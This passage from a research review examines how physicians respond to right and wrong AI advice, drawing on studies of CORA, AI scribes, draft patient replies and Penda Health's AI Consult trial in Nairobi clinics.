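| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but almost always kept it when no citation seemed to.

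A cited passage can cover the relevant disease and drug but omit the fact needed to answer the question. For example, an answer may recommend the wrong drug for a pregnant patient and cite a guideline passage that recommends it for adults in general. A doctor who opens the citation finds the disease and the drug there, and may conclude that the answer is correct.

It was reasonable for physicians to pay attention to the citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. A supportive citation is good evidence that an answer is right, but some wrong answers have one too, and it can mislead physicians when they most need a warning.

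The 34.8% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers did not randomly vary the citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already inclined to switch may have judged the cited passage more generously. Some questions may also have been confusing enough to make both the wrong answer and its citation look convincing.

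Even so, these physicians had read and judged the cited text before deciding, so a policy telling doctors to check the sources would not necessarily have prevented their mistakes.

### The balance of gains and losses

A tool raises the number of right decisions if clinicians correct more answers with it than they lose because of it:

chances to gain × relative AI reliance > chances to lose × (1 − relative self-reliance)

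In the CORA study, physicians were initially wrong when CORA was right in 171 cases, and they changed to the correct answer in 110 of them (64.3%). They were initially right when CORA was wrong in 48 cases, and changed to a wrong answer in 17 (35.4%). These counts exclude six cases in which physicians abandoned a correct answer even though CORA was right.

At these rates, the tool stops helping when there are about 1.8 chances to lose for every chance to gain (64.3 divided by 35.4). CORA had far fewer, at 0.28. The 1.8 limit is a rough estimate, ranging from about 1.2 at the pessimistic ends of the two confidence intervals to about 3.3 at the optimistic ends.

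The same tool can help one group of doctors and harm another, because better doctors have fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could change to wrong ones. If the doctor and the tool make mistakes independently, and doctors switch answers at the rates in the CORA study, doctors who are right 71% of the time would gain from a tool that is right more than about 57% of the time. Doctors who are right 90% of the time would need a tool that is right more than 83% of the time.

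A tool can therefore help doctors who are more accurate than it is, if they accept its right answers more readily than its wrong ones. In practice the tool would have to be somewhat more accurate than these figures, because doctors and software tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

The limit also depends on citations. When at least one citation seemed supportive, physicians gained from the advice in 76.9% of the cases where they could gain and lost in 65.2% of the cases where they could lose, so the limit falls to about 1.2 to 1. With no supportive citation, it rises to about 4 to 1.

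Counting answers also treats every mistake as equally serious. If losing a right answer harms a patient more than correcting a wrong one helps, the limit falls in proportion. With 110 gains and 17 losses, CORA would still do more good than harm unless the average loss mattered about 6.5 times as much as the average gain. A loss may matter that much in some decisions, such as whether to send a patient with chest pain home.

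### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the effect of wrong information in general, and that a physician might do just as badly after reading an error in a textbook or listening to a mistaken colleague. The trial can't rule this out, because all the planted errors came from ChatGPT and no group received the same errors from a person.

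Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

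The radiologists were much less accurate when the advice was wrong. They rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. This is another reason not to judge a hospital's risk by asking doctors whether they trust the software. The study could have missed a modest difference between the labels, and it had no group without advice.

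Physicians also varied widely. About 28% of the radiologists were wrong both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other physicians, about 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. With only two wrong suggestions per person, some of this variation must be due to chance.

Whether these errors count as automation bias depends partly on the definition. If the term means trusting a machine more than a person, the results of Gaube and colleagues are evidence against it. Chanda and colleagues associate it with indiscriminate deference, which would push relative self-reliance towards zero, but their physicians scored 64.6%. Under the definition used here, researchers have to know whether the clinician checked the advice, and the published scores from the trial by Qazi and colleagues do not show this. The trial is strong evidence that physicians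 did worse when offered wrong advice than when offered right advice, but weaker evidence of automation bias.

The same objection applies to the mammography study, which labeled all its suggestions as AI, and to the CORA study. The objection doesn't affect the calculation of gains and losses, which concerns how well physicians told right answers from wrong ones.

Whether doctors are misled more easily by AI than by colleagues matters when a hospital chooses a remedy. If they are just as easily misled by colleagues, warning them about AI may achieve less than getting them to form their own view before hearing anyone else's. Even then, one faulty model can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors, while a mistaken colleague usually misleads only a few.

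### Are planted errors too common?

Most of these researchers planted errors, because a study of a tool that is rarely wrong would need an enormous number of cases.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Source of the errors | Clinician's own answer recorded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, after ten right suggestions | Planted | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | 50% in the group with errors | Planted | No |
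| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | Planted | No |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | The model's own mistakes | Yes |

Sánchez objects that the error rate in the mammography study is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. That is a sound objection to using the results to estimate total harm, which depends on both how often the advice is wrong and how often clinicians follow it. In the CORA study, wrong advice turned 17 right answers into wrong ones in 736 decisions, or about 23 per 1,000. If the model had been wrong 1% of the time and physicians had reacted to its errors in the same way, the rate would have been about two per 1,000.

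But clinicians may react differently when errors are rare. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, making clinicians less able to detect the system's failures. Goddard reports similar evidence that people sometimes monitor a less reliable system better. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore exaggerate total harm while understating how often clinicians would miss a rare error.

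Frequent errors don't make clinicians reliably reject wrong advice either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 short cases, 11 of which included a wrong recommendation. After each case, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost points. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

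Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but still accepted them 50% of the time. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true rate may have been slightly higher. They recruited participants through an online panel without checking their professional credentials, and most were nurses judging diagnoses that a doctor would normally make. Participants also didn't give their own diagnosis first, so the 50% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone.

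The objection about planted errors does not apply in the same way to the CORA study, because the errors were the model's own. Its accuracy on the study's decisions was also close to its 86.4% accuracy on the larger question set from which the researchers drew the sample. Both figures come from exam questions for which CORA had classified its sources as sufficient, so its error rate in a clinic could be higher.

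Some real tools are also wrong much more often than the advice in any of these experiments. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before an independent evaluation covered 38,455 hospital stays. According to Sánchez, about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The experiments' error rates are too low to represent such a tool, though clinicians who see so many false alarms may stop responding to any alerts.

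### Specialists who rely on AI too little

Some specialists hardly ever change their answers after seeing AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience to classify 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant. The dermatologists answered first, then saw the AI's advice, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in some cases.

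| Measure | Physicians using CORA | Dermatologists judging images |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 64.3% (110 of 171) | 10.0% (139 of 1,384) |
| Relative self-reliance | 64.6% (31 of 48) | 85.6% (487 of 569) |
| Increase in accuracy | 11.8 points | About 1 point |

The dermatologists resisted most of the wrong advice, but they also rejected 90% of the advice that would have corrected them. They kept 1,245 wrong answers despite right advice and gave up only 82 right answers after wrong advice. If they had switched answers at the same rates as the physicians using CORA, their accuracy would have risen by about 13 points instead of one.

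High relative self-reliance therefore doesn't prove good judgement. The dermatologists gave up 14.4% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but only 10.0% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. By these measures, they were no better at accepting good advice than bad. Küper and colleagues report a separate measure of reliance that was very slightly higher for correct advice.

The dermatologists may have had good reasons to stay with their first answer. Judging a lesion from an image is central to their expertise, and a label of benign or malignant gave them little to check. The physicians using CORA had passages to read and questions that often depended on facts they could look up. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

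Küper and colleagues also found that wrong advice misled clinicians, in about one in seven of the cases where this could happen. But their results count against any claim that clinicians generally trust AI too much. If a hospital responded to the mammography study by warning dermatologists like those they studied to be more sceptical, it could easily make their decisions worse, because these dermatologists already rejected nine out of ten chances to correct a mistake.

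## Do clinicians check the notes and messages that AI drafts?

Clinicians edit most AI-drafted visit notes, though often by only a few words, and they don't use most AI-drafted replies to patients. Neither fact shows how well they check the text they keep. Studies of drafts with errors already known to the researchers suggest that physicians catch some of those errors but miss many.

### Why a draft is a stronger default than a recommendation

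An ambient scribe records a visit and turns the conversation into a draft note. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model selects and arranges what goes into the note. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft.

A doctor who ignores a suggested diagnosis still has to write one, whereas a draft note replaces the doctor's own writing. The doctor has to sign a note anyway, and signing the draft takes one step, while correcting it means finding the error, remembering what the patient said and rewriting the passage. The dermatologists who rejected nine out of ten useful corrections only had to keep their first answer, which a doctor who starts from a draft doesn't have.

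Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. Suppose a patient who has come about a painful knee mentions black stools on the way out, and the draft covers only the knee. Every sentence in the draft is true, so to notice the problem the doctor has to compare it with a memory of the visit, perhaps at the end of the day after 20 other patients. In *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) also point out that the reader has to recognize what is absent.

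Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something relevant that the notes left out. However, 44% of the inventions were serious, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues that found 25 omissions and two inventions per 100 AI summaries.

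O'Kane and colleagues report that, in direct comparison, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information from notes, but more likely to invent information or add irrelevant detail. A signed draft may so be more complete than the note the doctor would have written, but a doctor who only reviews a draft may never consider information it omits.

### How much of a scribe's note do clinicians change?

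*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor measured editing by counting the words that physicians added, replaced or deleted and dividing the total by the length of the final note. The median was 9.0%, or 27 words in a 300-word note. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

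Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation may reflect how well the drafts suited each specialty. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology, although the otolaryngology figure comes from only 21 notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply note-level data for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, and none of those came from dermatology, gynecology or endocrinology.

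The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. They found that 18% left out information, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% wrongly included or attributed something from the conversation. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. These errors included a wrong medication dose in the plan and a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

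These ratings make the 14.9% of notes left unedited less alarming. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so if the rest were similar, they could have left about two-thirds of all the notes unedited, far more than they did. But Taylor and colleagues did not link the ratings to the edits, so it is unclear whether the unedited notes were among the sound ones. If serious errors were spread evenly, about eight of the 143 unedited notes would have contained one. The physicians rated drafts of their own visits, so any error they failed to notice would be missing from both the ratings and the edits.

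Doctors at an emergency department in Melbourne added about eight words to an AI scribe's drafts for every word they deleted. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts, transcripts and final notes for 248 patients. The scribe wrote about 44,500 words, and the doctors added 18,140 and deleted 2,274. For the typical patient, they added 50 words and deleted none, and the final note was about 200 words long. These edits should have produced about 60,500 words in total, but the paper reports 54,140. This discrepancy is too small to explain why the doctors added so much more than they deleted.

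Most of the additions (722 of 872, or 83%) restored something the scribe had left out, according to an automated comparison with the transcript. The transcript could include the doctor's dictation as well as the conversation. So doctors can notice omissions, at least when they consider the missing detail important. The study can't show how many omissions they overlooked, because the researchers did not count relevant statements that were missing from both the draft and the final note.

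The Melbourne drafts were short (a median of 168 words), which may be why doctors mostly added to them. But in outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, final notes were slightly shorter than the drafts. Whether doctors add or cut text depends partly on whether the AI scribe writes too little or too much.

### What clinicians change, and why

Two studies from Irvine examine the edits themselves. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians, allowing more than one category per passage.

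| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Swapping everyday and medical terms | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Most edits concerned the patient's care rather than the wording. One clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", or replaced a firm diagnosis with a suspected one after a negative test. These clinicians had clearly read at least parts of the draft with care. But the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. They also did not check whether the draft or the final version was correct, so a changed dose could be a correction or a new mistake.

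*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, reports interviews with 30 clinicians about why they edit the drafts. Seventeen talked about protecting the accuracy of the record. In one case the scribe had recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's own. In another it had picked up a conversation about someone else's chemotherapy when a nurse came into the room.

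More of them mentioned other reasons for editing. Twenty-five wanted detail that their specialty needs, such as symptoms the patient denied having. Twenty-five edited for billing, legal or similar requirements. A neurosurgeon, for example, made sure the note recorded enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation. Twenty-six wanted the note to read more professionally or be quicker to review. These reasons overlap with accuracy, since a missing symptom can matter to both the insurer and the next doctor, but a physician can still rewrite half a note without correcting any false statements.

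Some clinicians also spoke details aloud during the visit so that the draft would need less editing. When a patient pointed to a rash, they said which arm it was on. They named their findings during the examination or summarized the plan at the end of the visit. Others inserted only the sections of the draft they trusted. The interviews covered heavy users and people with a special interest in the technology, so clinicians who had tried the scribe and given up were underrepresented.

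### What review did for dictated notes

O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This reduction can't be credited to doctors' review alone, because in the original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), professional transcriptionists corrected the notes before doctors reviewed them.

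The researchers carefully transcribed the recordings of 217 notes dictated in 2016 and compared each transcript with every version of the note. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. The percentages are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error.

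| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition only | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed about 91% of the significant errors, and the physicians removed about half of the rest. The physicians removed only 29% of all the errors the transcriptionists had left, so they seem to have concentrated on the significant ones. The physicians' review was useful, but it contributed much less than the drop from 63.6% to 7.8% suggests.

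Some physicians had apparently not read the notes closely. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. These marks were easy to see, but sixteen signed notes still contained them, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

A doctor who uses an ambient scribe normally has no transcriptionist, so hospitals can't assume that the doctor's review will bring errors down to 7.8%. Speech recognition in 2016 could turn "serial" into "cereal", which a reader notices at once, whereas a language model writes fluent sentences even when they are wrong. But a modern scribe may make fewer errors to begin with. Zhou and colleagues could not test how well physicians would have corrected the notes without a transcriptionist.

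### Draft replies to patient messages

In a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023, clinicians could start from a draft or a blank reply, as in the Dutch message system. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found that the 162 clinicians chose the draft for an average of 20% of the replies where one was available. In primary care, the average was 44% for pharmacists and about 15% for physicians and advanced practice providers. Clinicians who answered many messages tended to choose the draft less often, so only about one in seven of all replies with an available draft began with it.

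Rates of use were similar in other live pilots. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists one pilot in which clinicians used 12% of drafts and another in which use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a later period, after nurses had joined. In the second pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In a third, physicians spent longer reading messages once they had drafts. In example replies, they kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance.

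This is some reassurance that clinicians don't simply send whatever the software writes. It also helps explain why the drafts save little time. Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in reply time, although clinicians reported less mental workload and exhaustion. A study at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A hospital that counts on larger savings should consider whether they would come from clinicians no longer checking the drafts.

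Low use does not show that clinicians check the drafts they do use. To find out whether they do, researchers have to know which drafts are wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 practicing primary care physicians to answer 18 simulated patient messages using AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician addressed all four. Depending on the error, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unchanged.

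If physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors but sent only about 40% of the faulty drafts unchanged, then in roughly a quarter of cases they edited the draft but left the error in. Someone checking only whether physicians had edited the drafts would have counted those replies as reviewed.

The simulation was small, and the physicians were answering invented patients, whom they could not harm. A family doctor who has treated someone for ten years might spot a mistake that these physicians missed, but might also overlook one with 40 more messages waiting. The result is good evidence that physicians can overlook errors in a draft they are supposed to review, but a poor estimate of how often this happens in a clinic.

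AI sometimes writes dangerous drafts even when no one has planted errors in them. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Physicians judged that about 7% of the drafts risked severe harm or death if sent unedited.

### Good draft or poor check?

A doctor may make only light edits because the draft was good or because they checked a bad draft carelessly. The number of changed words can't distinguish these cases, because the most important correction may be very small. Zhou and colleagues found an error in which an added "no" turned an observed blockage of the bile duct into no blockage. Deleting that word from a 400-word note would change about 0.25% of it.

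Suppose two doctors each receive 100 draft notes, 20 of which contain a significant error, and each changes 5% of the words. The first doctor corrects 18 of the errors and leaves the style alone. The second corrects four, and also shortens sentences and adds billing details. Although both changed the same share of words, the first signs two notes with a significant error and the second signs 16.

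To tell these doctors apart, a hospital needs to know what was wrong with the drafts. The most direct method is for an independent reviewer to compare a random sample of drafts and signed notes, which must include notes that nobody edited, with the recording or transcript of the visit. The reviewer can then work out what share of the draft's errors the doctor corrected and whether the doctor introduced new ones. Only the recording or transcript will reveal omissions, because a reviewer who sees just the draft and the signed note has the same difficulty as the doctor in noticing what is missing.

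In extreme cases, the time between opening a note and signing it can help show whether a doctor read it. Akhlaghi and colleagues assume a reading speed of 238 words a minute, so a 400-word note would take about 100 seconds to read. A doctor who signs it ten seconds after first opening it has almost certainly not read it all. But a doctor who keeps it open for five minutes may not have read it either, because they may have been on the telephone.

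Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring over time how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all, to catch early signs that they have become less vigilant. A fall in editing could equally mean that the vendor has improved the software or that doctors have learned to speak in ways it handles well. A hospital would have to check a sample of notes to find out which explanation is right. Changes in acceptance rates for other kinds of advice are hard to interpret for the same reason.

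Clinicians should not assume that AI drafts are good. *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* describes a US Veterans Health Administration test in which 11 scribe tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same kind of staged visits. The tools' notes were consistently of lower quality.

Protecting patients' privacy makes such checks harder. Scribe products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. But deletion removes the best evidence of what a note left out. A hospital that wants to check notes and still delete the recordings would have to choose its sample, obtain any consent it needs and complete the review first.

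## What did one clinic network learn from ignored warnings?

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It built a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes, but within a month of launching the second version, it noticed that the warnings were having little effect. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one clinical officer says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to ask.

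### A tool that clinicians had to ask for

Penda introduced the first version of its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. To get advice, a clinician clicked a button in the patient's record and chose a type of feedback. An OpenAI language model then commented on the visit so far.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found in the logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024, so the 60% may describe a later period. Their interviews suggest that many visits went without advice because clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. A clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to click the button, and Obong’o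 and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives to tools that give advice only on request.

Clinicians often did not act on advice they had asked for. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response to the tool's output. In 362 visits, the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had offered helpful guidance.

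The panel considered 115 outputs (7.8%) potentially harmful. Clinicians wholly or partly adopted 67 of these (58%), but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This gap may overstate automation bias. When the team audited the outputs marked as major safety concerns, most turned out to be omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could adopt that advice by leaving the note unchanged, but they had to edit the note to adopt beneficial advice. A clinician who ignored every output would therefore seem to have adopted some of the harmful advice and none of the beneficial advice.

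Penda's own earlier audit had found nothing unsafe in 99 outputs. If 7.8% of outputs were unsafe, the audit should have found about eight, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

### A traffic light in the background

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to another, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action.

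- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a checkmark.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a critical safety issue and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

A clinician can acknowledge a red alert without agreeing with it or changing the plan. In one case where the plan did change, a clinician had prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, for a 17-month-old with diarrhea. The stool test had found no parasites that would justify the drug, and the clinician removed it after a red alert flagged this.

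Penda had to decide how serious a problem should be before an alert interrupted the clinician. In early tests, red alerts kept appearing when details were missing from the patient's history. Recording those details was reasonable, but it would have required far more writing than these clinicians normally do, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Penda added the green checkmark because, without it, clinicians had waited to see whether a warning was coming.

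### Warnings that came too late

Penda originally planned for the software to check the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it uncomfortable to take it back, so the software now checks each field as the clinician leaves it.

After the launch on 30 January 2025, Penda staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found another delay. Many clinicians were waiting on a slow system, because response times rose sharply with the number of requests arriving at once. Tests before launch had not revealed this. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds.

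Faster software could not help clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit, because their patients might have gone for their medicines before the clinician entered the prescription and the tool could check it. Penda coached these clinicians to write during the visit and wait for the tool's output before taking the next step, which was a major change for some.

All of these problems break the first review assumption, that the clinician sees the output before deciding. They are also easy to misread, because in a log, a red alert followed by an unchanged prescription looks like the clinician rejected the advice, even if the patient already had the medicine when the alert appeared.

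### Counting the visits "left in red"

Penda tracked how clinicians responded to the alerts mainly through the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last output in any category was red. If a clinician changes the plan after a red alert, the software checks it again and will probably return yellow or green, but if the clinician changes nothing, the visit stays red. A high rate can mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and disagreed.

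The rate means little without a comparison, because notes change during a visit anyway. A clinician may trigger a red alert by leaving out the temperature, then enter it a minute later without having seen any warning. Penda therefore randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to see the tool's outputs. For the others, it ran the tool in shadow mode to count how many red alerts would have appeared and how many cleared unseen.

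At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert. Visits were nearly as likely to end without one in the shadow group, where clinicians saw no alerts. Without that group for comparison, Penda might have taken the 60% or more of visits that ended without a red alert as a sign that clinicians were responding well.

Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so it looked at how clinicians received them. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians often ignored the alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were. Some clinicians may never have seen them, since Korom and colleagues report that red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks. During that time an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check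 of the child's breathing, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician in the shadow group, whose screen did not show the red alerts.

### Coaching and peer ranking

From March 2025, Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained it and coached others every week. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved the patient's care. Penda also sent each clinician with access to the tool their left-in-red rate and told them which tenth of their peers they ranked in. Many were surprised by their ranking. Managers publicly recognized the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

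The left-in-red rate fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. Those who saw the alerts also began to trigger fewer of them. The share of their visits in which the first output in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the shadow group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned what a note needs to contain to avoid a red output.

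The clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved least. The left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero at the 10th percentile, but at the 90th, where clinicians left the most visits in red, it rose again towards the end of the study. A low rank may not motivate clinicians who have already lost interest in the tool.

It is unclear how much the ranking contributed, because coaching, ranking, public recognition and the repaired, faster software all arrived within a few weeks, and no group received the software alone.

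### Did care improve?

The rollout study reported a total of 39,849 visits, although its group sizes add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the alerts. After coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Based on the published figures, about 49% of visits with the tool still had treatment errors, compared with about 57% of visits without it.

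| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The larger reductions after March suggest that the coaching helped, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap in every row. For diagnosis and treatment, chance could explain the difference.

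The physicians also judged each visit only from the clinician's notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which can look like better care. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

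OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. The raters did not know which group they were rating, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased the ratings, but an independent trial was still needed.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial, which ran from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms,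 needing emergency care and dying.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher in the AI group. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted difference was statistically significant.

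The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, argues in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly, because many primary care patients recover with little treatment. Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better.

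Unlike the rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. But it began four days after the rollout ended, when many of the clinicians had probably just been coached, so it is not a clean test of the tool without coaching.

### Why the panel faulted most decisions

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They considered 91.8% of the alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel found only 28.4% of these decisions justified.

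The trial's flow diagram shows that clinicians were not accepting bad advice, though that last number could suggest they were. The diagram traces each alert from the quality of the advice to the clinician's response and the panel's verdict.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Good or mostly good advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe or inappropriate advice | Decisions the panel found justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
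| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 6 | 9 | 180 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 532 | 25 | 16 | 86 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 206 | 9 | 17 | 18 |

The panel approved 92% of decisions to follow an alert fully, 15% of decisions to follow one partly and 8% of decisions to reject one. Of the 716 decisions it found unjustified, at least 634 involved good advice that the clinician had not fully followed, which is the main reason the overall approval rate was only 28.4%.

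The panel's standard may have been too strict. A clinician who stops an unnecessary antibiotic but does not add the recommended follow-up visit has followed only part of the alert, but it is the more important part. The clinician may also have known something that was not in the notes, such as that the patient could not afford another test. The physicians on the panel had read the AI's advice before judging the decision, so it could have anchored them too.

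Clinicians rejected bad alerts more often than good ones, refusing 17 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts (40%) and 206 of the 918 good ones (22%). But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind, and at least partly followed 25 of the 42 bad ones. Because AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already written, keeping the original plan is usually the easiest choice. This probably protects patients from some bad alerts but also keeps them from benefiting from many good ones.

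### Could rewarding clear screens cause undue acceptance?

Penda had good reason to push clinicians to respond, because most of the alerts were sound and clinicians were leaving many of them unanswered. But the left-in-red rate treats every red alert as correct, so a clinician who examines the patient and rightly rejects an alert counts the same as one who never reads it.

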